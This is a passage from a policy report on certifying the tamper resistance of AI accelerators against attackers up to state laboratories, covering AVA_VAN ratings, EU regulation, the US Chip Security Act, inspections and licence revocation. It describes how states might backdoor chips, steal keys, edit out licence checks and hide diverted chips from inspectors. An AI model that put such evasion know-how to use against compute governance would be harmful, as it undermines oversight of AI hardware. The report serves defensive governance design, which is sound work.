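The minimum hours per chip would need a new kind of requirement, because the AVA_VAN levels use only totals. There is a precedent in CEN's draft, which defines several requirements of its own, including one for regular testing after a product goes on sale. An accelerator profile could define a requirement that sets minimum scores and times for each phase, and certification bodies would have to agree on how to check it.

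The profile also has to describe the owner as an attacker. In its draft, CENELEC considers AVA_VAN.4 suitable for Trusted Platform Modules in laptops because it assumes that attackers of High potential are implausible there. An accelerator's root of trust does a similar job, so a chipmaker might copy that assumption. But the owner of an accelerator may have thousands of chips and a strong reason to attack them.

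The rule on written guidance would also need to change. CENELEC's draft, like current practice, allows guidance instead of a change to the chip as the remedy for a disqualifying attack. For an accelerator, guidance telling the data centre operator to keep a setting enabled would be useless if the operator were the attacker. The profile should accept guidance only when the chipmaker or board maker can carry it out permanently before the product reaches its owner.

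### Reassessment

Ratings become outdated, so a chip would need retesting after it goes on sale. CEN's draft would require regular security reviews and tests until the end of a product's life. For accelerators, the requirement could also list events that trigger an earlier review, such as a published attack on the same memory block or a new rental service for high-end laser equipment.

The regulator has to decide in advance what happens when a chip's rating falls below the required minimum. It could make licences expire sooner, inspect the chips more often, have them moved to a guarded site or set a date for retiring them. Without such a plan, a lower rating would have little effect, and the chipmaker would have a strong incentive to dispute every point.

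The requirement should also specify which edition of the rating table applies. CENELEC's draft cites version 2 of the smartcard rules, from February 2025, and states that only the cited edition applies. Fixing the edition gives chipmakers certainty, but it could keep an outdated equipment list in force. It might be better to use a fixed edition for the first certificate and the current edition for each reassessment.

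In December 2025, the European Commission amended the EUCC's rules on reassessing certified products and keeping their certificates valid over time (assurance continuity), and on certifying a series of products. Series certification could matter for accelerators if a manufacturer sells several versions with the same security block.

### AVA_VAN levels in European law

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) already uses AVA_VAN levels to sort chips into legal categories for the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The European Commission chose AVA_VAN because it is a widely used, standardised way to express how well a product resists attack.

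Three draft CENELEC standards give more detail. *Cybersecurity requirements for microprocessors and microcontrollers with security-related functionalities* (2026) covers ordinary processors with functions such as secure start-up. *Cybersecurity requirements for tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers* (2026) covers processors with some physical protection. The draft on smartcard platforms covers secure elements, which are small, strongly protected processors for keys and other sensitive data.

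| Product | Level in the regulation | Level in the draft standard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processors with security functions | None | AVA_VAN.1, or no claim |
| Tamper-resistant processors | AVA_VAN.2 or 3 | AVA_VAN.2 or 3 |
| Secure elements, including those inside larger chips | At least AVA_VAN.4 | AVA_VAN.4 or 5 |
| Application-specific chips and FPGAs with security functions | None | – |

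The regulation is binding, but it classifies a product by the protection its maker designed it to provide, and doesn't require every chip to reach a certain level. A secure element counts as a "critical" product, for which the EU can require a certificate or an independent assessment. A processor whose maker never tried to make it tamper-resistant falls into a category with lighter rules. A governance requirement would instead have to identify the accelerators that need protection first, and then set the level they must reach.

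An AI accelerator with security functions would most likely count as an application-specific chip, for which the regulation sets no level. Adding a secure element wouldn't change that. The European Commission explains that a product's core function determines its category, so a smartphone doesn't become a password manager just because it contains one. The manufacturer would still have to show that the whole product is secure, but it could do so without an AVA_VAN rating for the accelerator.

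A regulator could choose a level by analogy with CEN's draft, which assigns AVA_VAN.4 to pay-TV cards and AVA_VAN.5 to roots of trust, defence uses and critical infrastructure. An accelerator with a licence check resembles both groups, because its owner wants to defeat the restriction, as a pay-TV subscriber might, and its root of trust has to attest to the integrity of the rest of the system. AVA_VAN.5 seems more appropriate because an accelerator's owner usually has far more money than a television viewer.

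In CENELEC's draft, Moderate attack potential ranges from 24 to 30 points, but in ENISA's table it starts at 25. A chip whose easiest attack scores 24 might seem to pass under one document and fail under the other. To avoid such discrepancies, a legal requirement should refer to ENISA's table instead of copying its thresholds.

European standards bodies have also faced the problem of certificates that cover only part of a product. According to CEN-CENELEC (2025), an EUCC certificate can create a legal presumption that a product meets the Cyber Resilience Act. But if the laboratory evaluated only part of the product, the manufacturer can't claim the presumption unless it covers the rest with a new or updated security target or protection profile. A rule for accelerators could work the same way, so that a certificate for the root of trust wouldn't count as proof that the usage counter is secure.

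### What would US law require?

The US Chip Security Act would require advanced AI chips to have a way of showing whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden destination. It wasn't yet law in early December 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill and that negotiations over the final text were continuing. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip measures on 3 December that lawmakers want in that bill.

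The Chip Security Act doesn't seem to set a tamper standard. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main passages of the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. They require a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", but specify no attack-potential level or physical test. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware, a physical security measure or periodic audits at the customer's site. A chip could therefore comply without any tamper resistance if the Commerce Department accepted audits alone.

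The toughest option, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), is a signal that reveals the chip's location. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia privately told him it could implement them. Even if he is right, a chip that can report its location may not be able to stop its owner from falsifying the report.

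The deadline also makes a demanding hardware standard unlikely at first. The Commerce Department would have to impose the requirement within a year of the bill becoming law, using techniques that are feasible on the day it does. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing an accelerator's design takes one to four years. The first mechanisms would therefore probably rely on software and on security hardware already in the chips.

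A tamper standard could come later. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill would also direct the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse and theft. As part of that study, the department could ask laboratories to rate the security blocks in existing accelerators, which would show whether AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5 is a realistic target.

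Ansari describes US export controls that use performance thresholds to determine which chips need permission for export, and notes that the controls provide no way to check where a chip goes after its sale. These thresholds don't measure tamper resistance. It is less clear whether the conditions attached to individual export licences address it.

### Cost, delay and the choice of laboratory

The laboratory's own work would probably cost little compared with the chips. Even at a high rate of 1,000 euros an hour, including equipment, the 540 hours in ENISA's guideline would cost 540,000 euros, or 54 euros per chip for a production run of 10,000. The cost would rise if the laboratory had to examine more of the accelerator than its security block.

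The developer's costs are harder to estimate and could be much higher. The developer has to prepare design documents, secure the sites that hold them and may have to pay for audits of its suppliers. A weakness that only a change to the silicon can fix costs the most, because it requires new masks and another production run.

A laboratory could reduce that risk by attacking the security block on a small test chip before the accelerator's design is final, then checking the finished product for differences from the test chip. Composite evaluation would let one certified block serve several accelerators, but the laboratory would still have to examine each new layout and manufacturing process.

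How much a rating delays a release would depend on when testing starts. If the laboratory began only after the first finished chips arrived, every dispute over points could hold up sales. A regulator could reduce the delay by allowing provisional sales to supervised data centres, or by accepting AVA_VAN.4 for one generation and requiring AVA_VAN.5 for the next. The risk of provisional sales is that a chip could fail testing after its owner already has it.

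The smartcard laboratories have the most relevant experience, but they would need detailed designs of some of the world's most valuable chips. A US company might be reluctant to give these designs to a foreign laboratory, and export rules could restrict what it shares. A foreign government might distrust a laboratory that the chipmaker chose and paid.

For a domestic rule, the regulator could choose the laboratory and collect the fee from the chipmaker, which would weaken the laboratory's incentive to be lenient. Under an international agreement, each side could choose a laboratory, both laboratories could attack the same samples, and the lower score would count. This would roughly double the cost of testing and expose the design to more people, but it would show how closely the two laboratories' scores agree.

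## Where do the ratings fail against a state laboratory?

An AVA_VAN.5 certificate means that the evaluating laboratory found no workable attack below 31 points. Few people who want to clone a bank card could manage an attack above that threshold, so the smartcard industry has had little reason to measure resistance to harder attacks. A state that wants to remove an agreed limit from its accelerators may be able to carry out much harder ones. It may also get design files, test samples or the keys themselves without opening a chip, which the score can't reflect.

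### The scale stops too early

Suppose a state laboratory spends more than four months finding a successful attack, using experts in several fields and several bespoke tools. The same team can then repeat the attack on another chip in under a month. In ENISA's table, finding the attack earns 6 points for time, 7 for expertise and 7 for equipment, and repeating it earns 6, 6 and 8 for the same factors. The total is 40, even if the team used only public information and ruined fewer than ten chips.

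A chip whose easiest attack scores 40 gets the same AVA_VAN.5 certificate as one whose easiest attack scores 31. The testing laboratory probably wouldn't know that the 40-point attack exists. RAND's highest tier of attacker, about 1,000 people, would work roughly 6.5 million hours over three years, which is 12,000 times the 540 hours in ENISA's guideline for testing a new chip.

Adding a higher band wouldn't solve the problem, because the points for each factor are also capped. If an attack needs only public information and few samples, and the package isn't part of the evaluation, it can score at most 44 points (20 for finding the attack and 24 for repeating it). A chip could therefore reach a band starting at 45 only if attacking it required secret documents, many ruined samples or getting through a difficult package. A state can obtain the documents and samples more easily than anyone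 else.

### What the factors leave out

The points for time stop rising at four months, so a search of five months and one of three years both earn 6 points. The points also measure elapsed time, not labour. An attack that seems impractical because it would take one machine ten years could take a state with twenty machines six months. Reading out thousands of memory cells can easily be divided among machines like this. Working out an unfamiliar circuit probably can't, because the analysts have to build on one another's results.

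The points for expertise have a similar limit. ENISA lists six fields as examples, including cryptography, fault injection and reverse engineering, and experts in two of them earn as many points as experts in all six. Petrie warns that a state may also know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. An evaluation laboratory can't rate an attack that depends on one. The rating is also calculated for an attacker who has no polished procedures from earlier work, but a state laboratory may have spent decades developing them.

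A focused ion beam machine that costs 300,000 euros and a synchrotron, an X-ray source the size of a large building, would both count as Bespoke equipment. ENISA notes that manufacturers control most of the second-hand market in sophisticated tools. This hinders criminal groups, but a state with its own chip industry may already own such tools or be able to make a company lend them. Petrie points out that the most common ion beam machines cannot resolve the features of chips below 7 nanometres. An attacker would need a finer machine for these newer chips, but the rating would add no points for it.

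Points for knowledge make sense only if the developer can keep its design information secret. ENISA considers theft and insiders, but expects that somebody would probably notice the theft of the most closely held files. A government with legal power over the developer may not need to steal them, since it could order the company to hand them over and stay silent. Certification bodies can also see protected design information without lowering the points, and some of them are government agencies, as in Germany. If a government were willing to use what its own agency had learned, the knowledge points would be meaningless for that government. The chip with a class key that reached 32 points only because attackers needed Critical+ information would then drop to 23.

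ENISA's limit of 2,000 samples for identification doesn't depend on their price, and it may be no obstacle to a state. If an accelerator costs 30,000 dollars, 2,000 cost 60 million dollars, or 6 percent of a billion-dollar project's budget. A state that already owns tens of thousands wouldn't have to buy any. The limit of 500 samples for exploitation is more realistic, because hardly any attacker would destroy 500 accelerators to unlock one more.

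Much of a high score can consist of things that a state already has. In another invented example, finding the attack takes more than four months, experts in several fields, Critical information, 50 chips and several bespoke tools. One expert with one bespoke tool can then repeat it in under a week.

| Factor | Points in both phases | What a state might already have |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 | More machines, which can shorten the work but don't remove it |
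| Expertise | 11 | Permanent staff in every relevant field |
| Knowledge | 6 | Design files from theft, legal orders or its own agencies |
| Samples | 2 | A stock of accelerators |
| Equipment | 13 | A laboratory that it built for other purposes |
| Total | 42 | |

Only the 10 points for time represent something the state would still have to spend on this chip. No rating scheme does this subtraction, and few states would have everything in the last column. But the subtraction shows why a rating well above 31 may offer less protection than it seems to.

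### Tampering before the chip is sold

Ansari considers supply-chain compromise a more serious state threat than attacks on finished chips. An attacker who inserts a backdoor during design, manufacture or packaging gives the whole production run the same weakness. The rating has no factor for this, because it measures how hard it is to defeat a genuine chip. A testing laboratory could correctly give the easiest attack on its samples 40 points while the factory ships chips that differ from those samples only by a backdoor.

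Common Criteria addresses part of the problem through audits of the sites where the developer and its subcontractors work, but the audits don't add points for resistance to a backdoor. They also focus on keeping outsiders and dishonest employees away from the design, so an auditor might not notice a change that the company made on its government's orders.

A state that hosts the chips' designer or factory could do this much more easily than one that only imports accelerators. The importing state also has to worry that a hidden function might switch off its chips or leak its data. Petrie lists both among the things his off-switch must not allow.

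To find backdoors, Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips. If every chip has the backdoor, one chip is enough, as long as the inspectors recognise the change. If only one chip in a hundred has it, they would need about 300 chips for a 95 percent chance of including a bad one. Checking a scanned layout against the code that describes the circuit is also an open research challenge, according to Baker and colleagues.

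A separate processor that monitors the accelerator creates another opportunity for attack. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) warn that somebody could intercept the supply chain and obtain accelerators without restrictions. They suggest pairing each accelerator cryptographically with one monitoring processor, so that the accelerator can't run without it. They also propose using three monitoring processors from different manufacturers and following the majority, so that a backdoor in one processor wouldn't be enough to defeat the monitoring. However, they add that using more suppliers may increase the risk that a single compromised processor sabotages the accelerator.

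### What is publicly known about state laboratories

There is little public evidence, and some of it is old. In March 2015 the news site The Intercept described documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for US intelligence. They included summaries of talks from a yearly CIA-sponsored conference on attacking secure hardware. Researchers from Sandia National Laboratories, which work for the US government, were trying to extract a secret key from the A4 processor in Apple's phones and tablets, both by measuring the chip's emissions and by taking the chip apart. A talk from 2010 described power-analysis attacks on Trusted Platform Modules from five manufacturers.

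The Apple key was apparently a class key, so extracting it once would have helped against every device with that processor. It isn't clear from the documents whether anyone obtained it, but they show that the US government was paying for attacks on commercial security chips by about 2010. They are weaker evidence of exceptional skill, because commercial laboratories were already using power analysis by then. The work also didn't require anyone to alter a chip and return it to service, which an owner might have to do to remove a limit from an accelerator.

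A month earlier, The Intercept had reported that British and American intelligence agencies broke into the network of Gemalto, a large maker of SIM cards, and stole encryption keys in bulk. Within a week, Gemalto accepted that the agencies had probably attacked it in 2010 and 2011, but said the attacks had reached only its office networks and couldn't have resulted in the theft of SIM keys on a massive scale.

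The two accounts differ on the number of keys, but in both the agencies attacked the company rather than the chips. Each SIM card has its own key, but this offers little protection if somebody can copy a file listing them all. A manufacturer that kept the private keys of its accelerators would create the same weakness. It could avoid this by having each chip generate its own key and never release it, although a state could still try to steal the keys that sign firmware or licences.

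IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, set up a programme called RAVEN to speed up the imaging of chips. Its goal was to image and reconstruct every layer in one square centimetre of a 10-nanometre chip in less than 25 days. At that rate, one machine would need about 205 days for a die of 820 square millimetres, the size that Petrie and colleagues use in a cooling calculation for a GPU. The goal shows what speed IARPA thought worth funding, but it isn't evidence that such a machine exists.

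In 2024 researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland and their colleagues published synchrotron X-ray images of part of a commercial processor, with a resolution of about 4 nanometres, fine enough to show individual wires in a modern chip. But their sample was only micrometres across. An 820-square-millimetre die would yield more than eight million pieces of ten by ten micrometres, so imaging a whole accelerator this way would be an enormous job, though imaging just its root of trust would be a much smaller one.

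Both kinds of imaging would mainly help a state find an attack. Images of the wiring could reveal how a security block works, or perhaps a class key built into the circuit. The images wouldn't reset another chip's usage counter or remove that chip's limits. Inspectors looking for backdoors could use the same tools.

None of this evidence involves a state attacking an AI accelerator in use. States have good reasons to keep both such attacks and their best defences secret. Petrie and Aarne mention rumours of US government hardware-security projects that may be more advanced than anything on sale.

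### Device keys and revocation

If every chip has its own key, a state that extracts one key can't use it to sign reports for the rest of its fleet. The regulator can also revoke the key. ENISA gives credit for revocation when a card's keys stop working within days of a reported loss, but this relies on an honest cardholder to report the loss, and a state that opens its own accelerators won't report them missing.

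The hardware could provide the warning instead. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design that wipes the chip's private signing key when someone tampers with the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator should frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that somebody can investigate any chip that stops sending it. Ordinary faults would also stop the signal. If each of 100,000 chips missed its signal once in five years, investigators would have about 55 cases a day. And if the state copied the key without setting off the sensors, it could keep sending "all OK" from anywhere.

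Revocation is more powerful if the chip needs a regular licence to run. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes refusing licences to chips that have gone missing, which requires no physical access to them. This works only while the chip still checks its licence, so it fails once a state has edited that check out of the circuit.

The private key that signs licences is an even better target than the keys in the chips, because anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences. Petrie's main design stores the matching public key in the chip's wiring, so that nobody can change it after manufacture. This prevents an owner from substituting his own key, but it also prevents the regulator from replacing the public key if somebody steals the private one. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several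 independent parties to cooperate in signing. If those parties are in different countries, no single government can seize enough keys to issue a licence.

### How much does each chip cost the state?

Ansari argues that states can't attack thousands of chips one by one, which is the best reason to think that tamper resistance can still be useful against them. This fits with a design goal that Petrie and colleagues set in 2024, that designers who can't make an attack impossible should make it too expensive to be worthwhile on each device. This defence works even if the regulator has no access to the chips.

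Nobody seems to know what it would cost a state to defeat the best secure enclosures. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues thought it unclear whether states could defeat them at all. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne concluded that states "can likely compromise" these enclosures, but still found it difficult to estimate the cost of compromising each additional device. As both reports note, the public literature suggests that the enclosures are very difficult to defeat, but few people who have defeated one for a government would publish the details.

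Automation could greatly reduce the machine time an attack needs. The estimate of almost 3,900 machine-years for defeating Petrie's off-switch on 10,000 chips assumed ten minutes per edit. If a state built a machine that needed only ten seconds, the job would take about 64 machine-years, or 16 if the machines ran day and night. That speed is hypothetical, and the fine features of modern chips might make it unattainable. Petrie and colleagues also ask whether an automated ion beam could quickly repair chips that disable themselves by permanently setting thousands of antifuses.

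A state might also avoid having to attack each chip physically. It could take apart a few chips to understand the firmware and circuits, find a logical flaw, and exploit it through software on every accelerator it owns. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* treats this as one of the main dangers of an agreement in which chips enforce the rules automatically. The state that found the flaw could become the only one free of the rules. If rule changes needed its signature, it could also block the repair.

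The smartcard method would rate such an attack sensibly if an evaluation laboratory found it. Finding the attack might score the full 20 points, and repeating it could score as few as 2, for the use of an ordinary computer. The total of 22 would disqualify the chip at AVA_VAN.5. But a laboratory with a few months for the evaluation is unlikely to make a discovery that took the state years.

### Seals, cameras and inspectors

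A chip doesn't have to survive every attack if inspectors can detect attacks afterwards. Ansari recommends this approach for states and compares it to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency keeps accounts of declared nuclear material and combines them with site visits, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. For accelerators, the equivalents would be a register of chips, seals on their enclosures, cameras in data centres and short-notice inspections.

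Petrie and Aarne think that the seals and cameras used in nuclear monitoring would be fairly simple to adapt, especially as data centres usually have cameras already. They note that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but they expect a state to have trouble doing so on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing.

Basic statistics support that expectation. Suppose that a state has 10,000 accelerators and inspectors choose some at random. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip, they would have to examine roughly this many:

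| Altered chips | If an examination always reveals tampering | If it does so half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 60 |
| 100 | 300 | 600 |
| 10 | 2,600 | 5,200 |

Inspections are therefore an efficient defence against unlocking a fleet, even if many examinations fail, but they work poorly where a handful of altered chips would be enough for the attacker. Some alterations might be visible only in a cross-section of the chip, in which case every examination would destroy an accelerator. At 30,000 dollars per accelerator, a sample of 300 would cost 9 million dollars.

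Tamper evidence depends more directly on access to the chips than the other responses to a state attacker. Petrie and colleagues consider it useful only where people can inspect the hardware and don't have to prevent misuse immediately. Inspectors can't watch continuously, and visits take a lot of labour. Ansari cites an auditing framework whose highest level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests and continuous monitoring. Its creators don't consider that level feasible yet.

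A state can refuse to admit the inspectors, though other states could treat the refusal as a sign of cheating. Hiding chips is less conspicuous. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes how a government could let some chips "go missing" and secretly move them to another data centre. The excuse is plausible only if chips are sometimes lost by accident. If a country has a million accelerators and normally can't account for 0.5 percent of them, or 5,000, the loss of another thousand could go unnoticed.

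The usefulness of inspections also depends on how quickly other states can respond when they discover cheating. If the agreement relies on verification alone, they can abandon it at once. But if their own chips enforce the rules automatically, they must first find a way to remove the restrictions, which the cheating state already has. Stronger enforcement could therefore give a successful attacker a longer lead.

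### Several barriers at once

Designers can combine different protections so that a state has to defeat several of them. Petrie and Aarne suggest surrounding a protected chip with a larger enclosure, which would make it harder to position a tool such as an ion beam machine. Different sensors can also make up for one another's weaknesses. An enclosure that generates a key from its own physical properties needs no battery, but may take seconds to detect damage. Active sensors can respond in milliseconds, but need power even when the accelerator is off.

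The attack-potential score shows little of this benefit. In the 40-point example, expertise and equipment already have maximum points. If an added enclosure increased the time per chip from three weeks to six, the total would rise by only 2 points, although the state would need twice as many machines to unlock a fleet in the same time. The scale can therefore understate improvements in defence as well as the attacker's abilities.

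A state that defeated every sensor in a data centre would still have to keep its technicians quiet. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work as three of their six layers of verification. Attacking thousands of chips one by one would make secrecy harder, since it needs many machines and many people to run them. Intelligence agencies can also look for the project without permission to enter the building. Baker and colleagues are unsure how effective these methods would be, because they depend on how many people know about the project and how loyal those people are.

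For now, the personnel-based layers may be more useful than the technical ones. Baker and colleagues think they could provide some assurance with little preparation, but expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

The benefit of several layers also depends on how independent they are. If three layers each have a 50 percent chance of missing a violation, and they fail independently, all three will miss it 12.5 percent of the time. If the same compromised supplier made the chip's security block and the device that monitors it, those two could fail together, which would double the chance of a miss to 25 percent.
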